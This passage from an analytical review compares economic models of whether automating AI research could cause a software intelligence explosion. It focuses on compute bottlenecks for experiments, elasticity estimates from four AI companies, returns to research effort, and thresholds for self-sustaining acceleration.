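Start with $K = L = 1$, so that research effort is also 1, and keep compute fixed. As AI researchers join the human ones and $L$ grows without limit, $1/L$ shrinks to nothing and $F$ approaches 2. Unlimited AI researchers at most double research effort. At $\sigma = 1$ or above there is no ceiling:

| Research labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
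|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| Unlimited | 2 | No ceiling | No ceiling |

The ceiling can be high even when $\sigma$ is below 1. With equal weights, it is 1.3 at $\sigma = 0.25$, 16 at 0.8 and 512 at 0.9. The ceiling also depends on how scarce compute is initially. At $\sigma = 0.5$, lowering the weight on compute from 0.5 to 0.2 raises the ceiling from 2 to 5.

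To close the loop, Whitfill and Wu suppose that somebody invents an AI that can do everything a human researcher does. The number of copies a company can run grows with algorithmic efficiency, so discoveries add researchers, who make more discoveries. With all compute fixed, efficiency grows explosively under these conditions:

| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|
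| σ below 1 | φ > 1 |
| σ exactly 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 |
| σ above 1 | φ + λ > 1 |

In the top row, fixed compute caps research effort, so extra AI researchers eventually stop helping. Growth could explode only if ideas became easier to find, and then it would explode even with a constant number of human researchers. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible. In the bottom row, an explosion is possible, since some estimates of $\phi + \lambda$ are above 1.

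### Opposite estimates from the same four companies

Whitfill and Wu estimated $\sigma$ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how the companies' mix of compute and staff changed as the price of compute fell relative to wages. When they measured compute in FLOP, $\sigma$ was 2.58, meaning that people and compute replace each other easily.

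They then tried a version in which researchers need experiments close to the size of the company's largest models. Its compute input is the number of such experiments,

$$E = x\,\frac{K_{\text{research}}}{K_{\text{training}}}$$

where $x$ is the benefit of extrapolating from smaller runs. If a run with a thousandth of the compute predicts the full-size result accurately, $x$ is 1,000. In this version $\sigma$ came out at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that people and experiments are useful only in fixed proportions.

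A simplified example shows how the same data can give both estimates. Suppose wages stay the same, the price of a FLOP falls to a tenth, and frontier training runs grow a hundredfold. A company responds by using 100 times as many FLOP per researcher. If compute is measured in FLOP, a 10-fold fall in price led to a 100-fold rise in use per researcher, which gives $\sigma = 2$. But a frontier-size experiment now takes 100 times as many FLOP, so it costs 10 times as much as before. The number of experiments per researcher hasn't changed despite the higher price, which gives $\sigma = 0$. The estimates differ because the second assumes that useful experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs.

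The data are too weak to show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the staff figures don't separate researchers from other employees. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI's spending shares suggest that experiments and other research take several times as much compute as final training runs. Assuming the wrong ratio doesn't distort the estimates if the true ratio is constant, but it could distort both if the true ratio changes.

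The constant ratio is a particular problem for the version with frontier experiments, because it implies that the number of such experiments a company could run never grew unless extrapolation improved. Yet Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that headcount at OpenAI and Anthropic grew two- to threefold a year. A company would have had no reason to keep hiring researchers without running more experiments if the two were useful only in fixed proportions, so at least one of the assumptions must be wrong.

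The high estimate is also less secure because it fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently. They describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, the threshold in their theory. The practical difference is smaller than the theory suggests, because with equal weights the ceiling at 0.89 is about 300 times the starting level.

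### Do experiments have to grow with the frontier?

The optimistic argument starts from the size of the AI workforce. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) argues that if AI automates AI research, feedback from better software could overcome diminishing returns. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls the need for compute-heavy experiments one of the strongest objections.

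Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, call the evidence on this objection mixed. The 22 authors include Clune, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. They accept that if experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier runs grow, the limited data suggest a software-driven explosion isn't possible. But they don't think anyone has established that experiments need proportionally more.

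The case for small experiments rests partly on scaling laws, which have successfully extrapolated from small runs. Chan and colleagues expect that more research could improve this extrapolation. They also suggest that software progress could reduce the compute that experiments need, and that AI researchers could favour approaches that need less compute or no experiments. Half of the innovations that Barnett catalogued would have fitted within a very small compute budget.

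The argument for large experiments is that some changes help far more at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule.

Good extrapolation today isn't enough to remove the bottleneck. Suppose a company can learn what it needs from runs with 1/300 of the compute of its largest model. If that model's compute grows fourfold, so does the compute needed for a run at 1/300 of its size. To keep using experiments of the old size, the company would have to extrapolate over a factor of 1,200. So Whitfill and Wu find that a constant $x$, however large, changes neither their estimate of $\sigma$ nor their conditions for an explosion. It would help if $x$ rose as AI researchers got better at designing and interpreting small runs.

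If all compute stopped growing, the largest training runs and the experiments they require would stop growing too. Both versions of Whitfill and Wu's model would then have the same fixed supply of experiments. Their forecasts would still be opposite because the two versions yield different estimates of $\sigma$ from the years when compute was growing.

Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) proposes giving research teams randomized compute budgets to measure how compute affects their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest starting with a cheaper survey that asks managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

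### What compute does to the returns on research

Many forecasts of an intelligence explosion use a single number, the returns to research effort, $r = \lambda/(1-\phi)$. If AI has fully automated research and nothing else limits progress, it accelerates when $r$ is above 1 and slows when $r$ is below 1. Chan and colleagues use estimates by Ho and Whitfill, whose central values for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. Two of the three 90% intervals include values below 1.

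Using the average of these estimates, Chan and colleagues calculate that each doubling of software quality would take 76% as long as the one before. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months. They assume that $\lambda$ is 1.4, so doubling the number of researchers would more than double progress. Whitfill and Wu limit $\lambda$ to 1, because parallel researchers duplicate each other's work. With $\lambda = 1$ and the same $r$, progress would take about two years to become ten times as fast.

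That change matters much less than adding experimental compute. At $\sigma = 1$, Whitfill and Wu's condition for an explosion is equivalent to

$$r(1-\gamma) > 1$$

because only the labour part of research effort grows when AI researchers multiply. Ho and Whitfill calculate that a weight of about two thirds on compute cuts the effective returns roughly threefold, to below 1. By the formula, an explosion requires a compute weight below 17% if $r$ is 1.2, and below 47% if it is 1.9.

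Chan and colleagues also warn that historical estimates of $r$ are probably too high for a scenario with fixed compute, because some gains they credit to research may have needed bigger training runs. Other errors could make the estimates too low, since most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate a roughly 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and a roughly 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. The results above suggest that such forecasts depend heavily on their assumptions about experiments.

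### A threshold of 15%

Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing a formula for how people, AI and experiments combine. They ask only how strongly a gain in capability feeds back into more research, and multiply the elasticities around the loop. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. Self-sustaining acceleration requires

$$\frac{g_A}{g_R} \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

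| Term | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $g_A/g_R$ | Growth in algorithmic efficiency relative to growth in research effort | 1 |
| $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ | How much research effort rises with AI capability | Unknown |
| $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ | How much capability rises with algorithmic efficiency | 6.5 |

The value of 1 comes from two growth rates. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so has research effort, meaning the combined input of people, experimental compute and AI labour. The last term measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The 6.5 means that doubling effective training compute adds about 4.5 points to that score.

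For the pace of progress to hold, each extra point on the index has to raise research effort by about 15% (1 divided by 6.5). Gaining a point takes about 15% more algorithmic efficiency, and at a return of 1, finding another 15% in the same time takes 15% more research effort. If the new model adds more than that, progress speeds up. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching models would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive to keep the pace.

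The estimate of the actual figure is very rough. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff later estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. Reaching 15% per point would have required a nearly twelvefold gain.

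The 9% is probably too high as an average, because the fourfold gain is likely an overestimate and applies only to people's work. A gain of 1.4 to 2 times, the range in METR's survey of technical workers, would be 2–4% per point. But the current figure could be higher than the average. If the whole fourfold gain had come over the last eight points, the current figure would be 17%, enough to meet the condition. Cunningham and colleagues believe the figure has been increasing.

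### The weakest inputs

Cunningham and colleagues say they have "almost no evidence" for the middle term. Productivity studies measure how much faster people work with AI, but hardly any relate that speedup to differences in capability between models.

The threshold itself also depends on disputed growth rates. Using other published estimates of yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency, and leaving everything else the same, gives:

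| Growth in algorithmic efficiency per year | Where the estimate comes from | Threshold per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | Pretraining at small scale | 42% |
| 2.5× | Pretraining at frontier scale | 18% |
| 3× | Pretraining, the value used | 15% |
| 10× | Anson Ho's guess for all stages of training | 7% |

At the highest growth rate, the 9% estimate passes the test. But faster growth in research effort raises the threshold, from 15% at threefold a year to about 23% at fivefold. OpenAI's rapid increase in compute for coding agents suggests that effort may now be growing much more than threefold a year. Cunningham and colleagues can't calculate the true rate because companies don't publish how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI.

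The 6.5 is better measured, but it describes how capability responds to training compute. Using it for algorithmic efficiency assumes that better algorithms are worth the same as more compute at every scale. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case in which that fails:

$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

where $T$ is training compute. With $T = 100$, raising $A$ from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it to 200 adds nothing. A company with fixed compute would run out of useful improvements however good its researchers were. On the other hand, researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because compute was growing. With fixed compute, they would have more reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as academic groups already do to some extent.

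If a company divides its spending efficiently, the middle term can also be estimated as the share of research spending that goes to running AI, multiplied by a factor of 0.15 to 0.3 for the value of better AI compared with more of it. At a factor of 0.3, running AI would have to take just over half of research spending to reach the threshold, while at 0.15 even the entire budget would fall slightly short. The factor comes from a 2023 comparison of separate studies, so it may not fit current models.

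This calculation leaves out the possibility that better AI might choose better experiments, which could ease the experimental bottleneck. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems' choices with those of human experts, finds that better choices double the value of experimental compute every 4.6 index points, or add about 15% per point. The overall gain is proportional to the share of research spending that goes to experiments directed by AI.

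In a fully automated lab, all spending goes either to running AI or to experiments that AI directs. With the lower factor of 0.15, the two channels together total about 15% per point, almost exactly the threshold, however the lab divides its budget. With the higher factor, they exceed the threshold for nearly any division. *TasteVal* calls its results naive extrapolations, which assume that AI's choices improve as quickly in frontier research as on the test.

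Some evidence also suggests that extra AI labour soon stops helping. Cunningham and colleagues report a METR test in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human labour cost about $2,500 per 1% speedup, and spending more on it kept producing gains for longer.

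A loop could also accelerate for a while and then stall. Suppose training consists of two processes that each initially use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no compute, overall efficiency would only double. A benchmark that measured only the improved process would show large gains even as overall efficiency approached that limit.

### More AI labour or more capable AI

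Most of these models treat research labour as a single quantity, so enough mediocre researchers can replace a brilliant one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work AI does on those tasks per unit of compute used to run it. The tasks are complements, so research needs all of them. An intelligence explosion with fixed compute and staff requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough.

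Efficiency alone isn't enough because the tasks that AI can't do limit research capacity. If people still have to do a tenth of the tasks, capacity has a ceiling even with unlimited AI labour. If extra work on one task can't make up for less work on another, that ceiling is 10 times what the staff could do alone. At Tadepalli's baseline elasticity of substitution between tasks, 0.61, it is about 370 times.

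Greater capability alone isn't enough, because a fixed amount of AI labour has to cover more tasks. If a company has 1,000 researchers and enough compute for AI to do the work of 1,000 more, its research capacity can't exceed that of 2,000 researchers, however many tasks AI learns to do.

Tadepalli calculates a return for each, which has to be above 1. For efficiency, the return is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research staff, or 0.92/0.86 = 1.07. Both growth rates are continuous, equivalent to about 2.5-fold and 2.4-fold a year. Each doubling of research input therefore brings slightly more than one doubling of efficiency.

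The return on capability is 3.45. It depends on METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI completes with 50% success. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of its growth to software. The paper uses the lengths of 96 tasks in METR's tests to estimate that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. This is a bold extrapolation, because METR chose the tasks for testing AI, and they may not represent the daily work of research staff.

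Since the inputs are uncertain, Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations from plausible ranges. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of them, and efficiency had the lower return in 80%. Tadepalli warns against treating 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the share depends on the ranges chosen. The finding that efficiency is the more likely limit is more robust.

The growth rate of efficiency accounts for more of the uncertainty than all the other inputs combined. Tadepalli pooled four estimates of it. Using only the estimate from the falling price of running open models would give a return of 1.36, while using only the part of Gundlach and colleagues' historical gain that didn't depend on scale would give 0.10. As in the other models, the disagreement about scale is large enough to reverse the answer.

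Tadepalli's model omits experimental compute, as the paper acknowledges. The 49% therefore concerns whether AI labour could replace human labour quickly enough, assuming that compute for experiments never runs short. If Whitfill and Wu's low estimate is right, that compute would run short almost immediately.

### What the models imply for different budgets

These models describe companies whose discoveries improve the AI that does their research. An academic group usually has no such loop. It can find a better algorithm with small experiments, but its own AI tools improve only if a company adopts the result.

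A frontier company has the loop, but its compute is also growing, and that growth alone produces rapid progress without acceleration. At a return of 1, tripling research effort each year triples efficiency each year, which is a steady growth rate. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a model of how to pace AI development, gives compute growth a larger role. It assumes, rather than estimates from data, an elasticity of one half, so quadrupling research compute doubles research speed. In its main scenario, compute quadruples every year, so research speed doubles every year even before any benefit from better AI.

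More capable AI can also fund more compute. Cunningham and colleagues add this economic loop to their condition but don't calibrate it. Their 9% estimate contributes about 0.56 toward the 1 that the condition requires. By their formula, more training compute would supply the rest if each extra index point raised a company's budget by about 7%. However, companies still get most of their money from investors, and data centres take far longer to build than software. If useful experiments must get larger as the frontier advances, some of the extra compute would only keep the number of experiments constant.

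| Budget | Break-even rule | Whitfill and Wu | Cunningham and colleagues | Tadepalli |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic group | A search often pays only if other people use the result | Small experiments suffice if compute counts in FLOP. If frontier experiments are necessary, the group can afford almost none | No closed loop unless a company adopts the findings | No closed loop, though cheaper AI labour helps |
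| Frontier company today | A small search pays easily because final runs are large | More AI labour helps a lot at σ = 2.58 and hardly at all near 0 | About 9% per point, against a threshold of 15%, so progress is faster but not self-sustaining | Efficiency is close to its threshold and capability well above it |
| Fixed compute, many AI researchers | Searches pay while useful improvements remain | No ceiling at σ = 2.58, though an explosion also needs φ + λ > 1. Near 0, a ceiling almost at once | With full automation and better choice of experiments, roughly at the threshold or above it | Explosion in 49% of draws, if experiments are not a limit |
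| Growing compute | Small searches pay more easily each year if their results transfer to larger runs | Both inputs can grow if compute counts in FLOP. The number of frontier experiments stays flat if training runs grow as fast | Economic loops make acceleration easier by an unmeasured amount | Not covered, because the model holds compute fixed |
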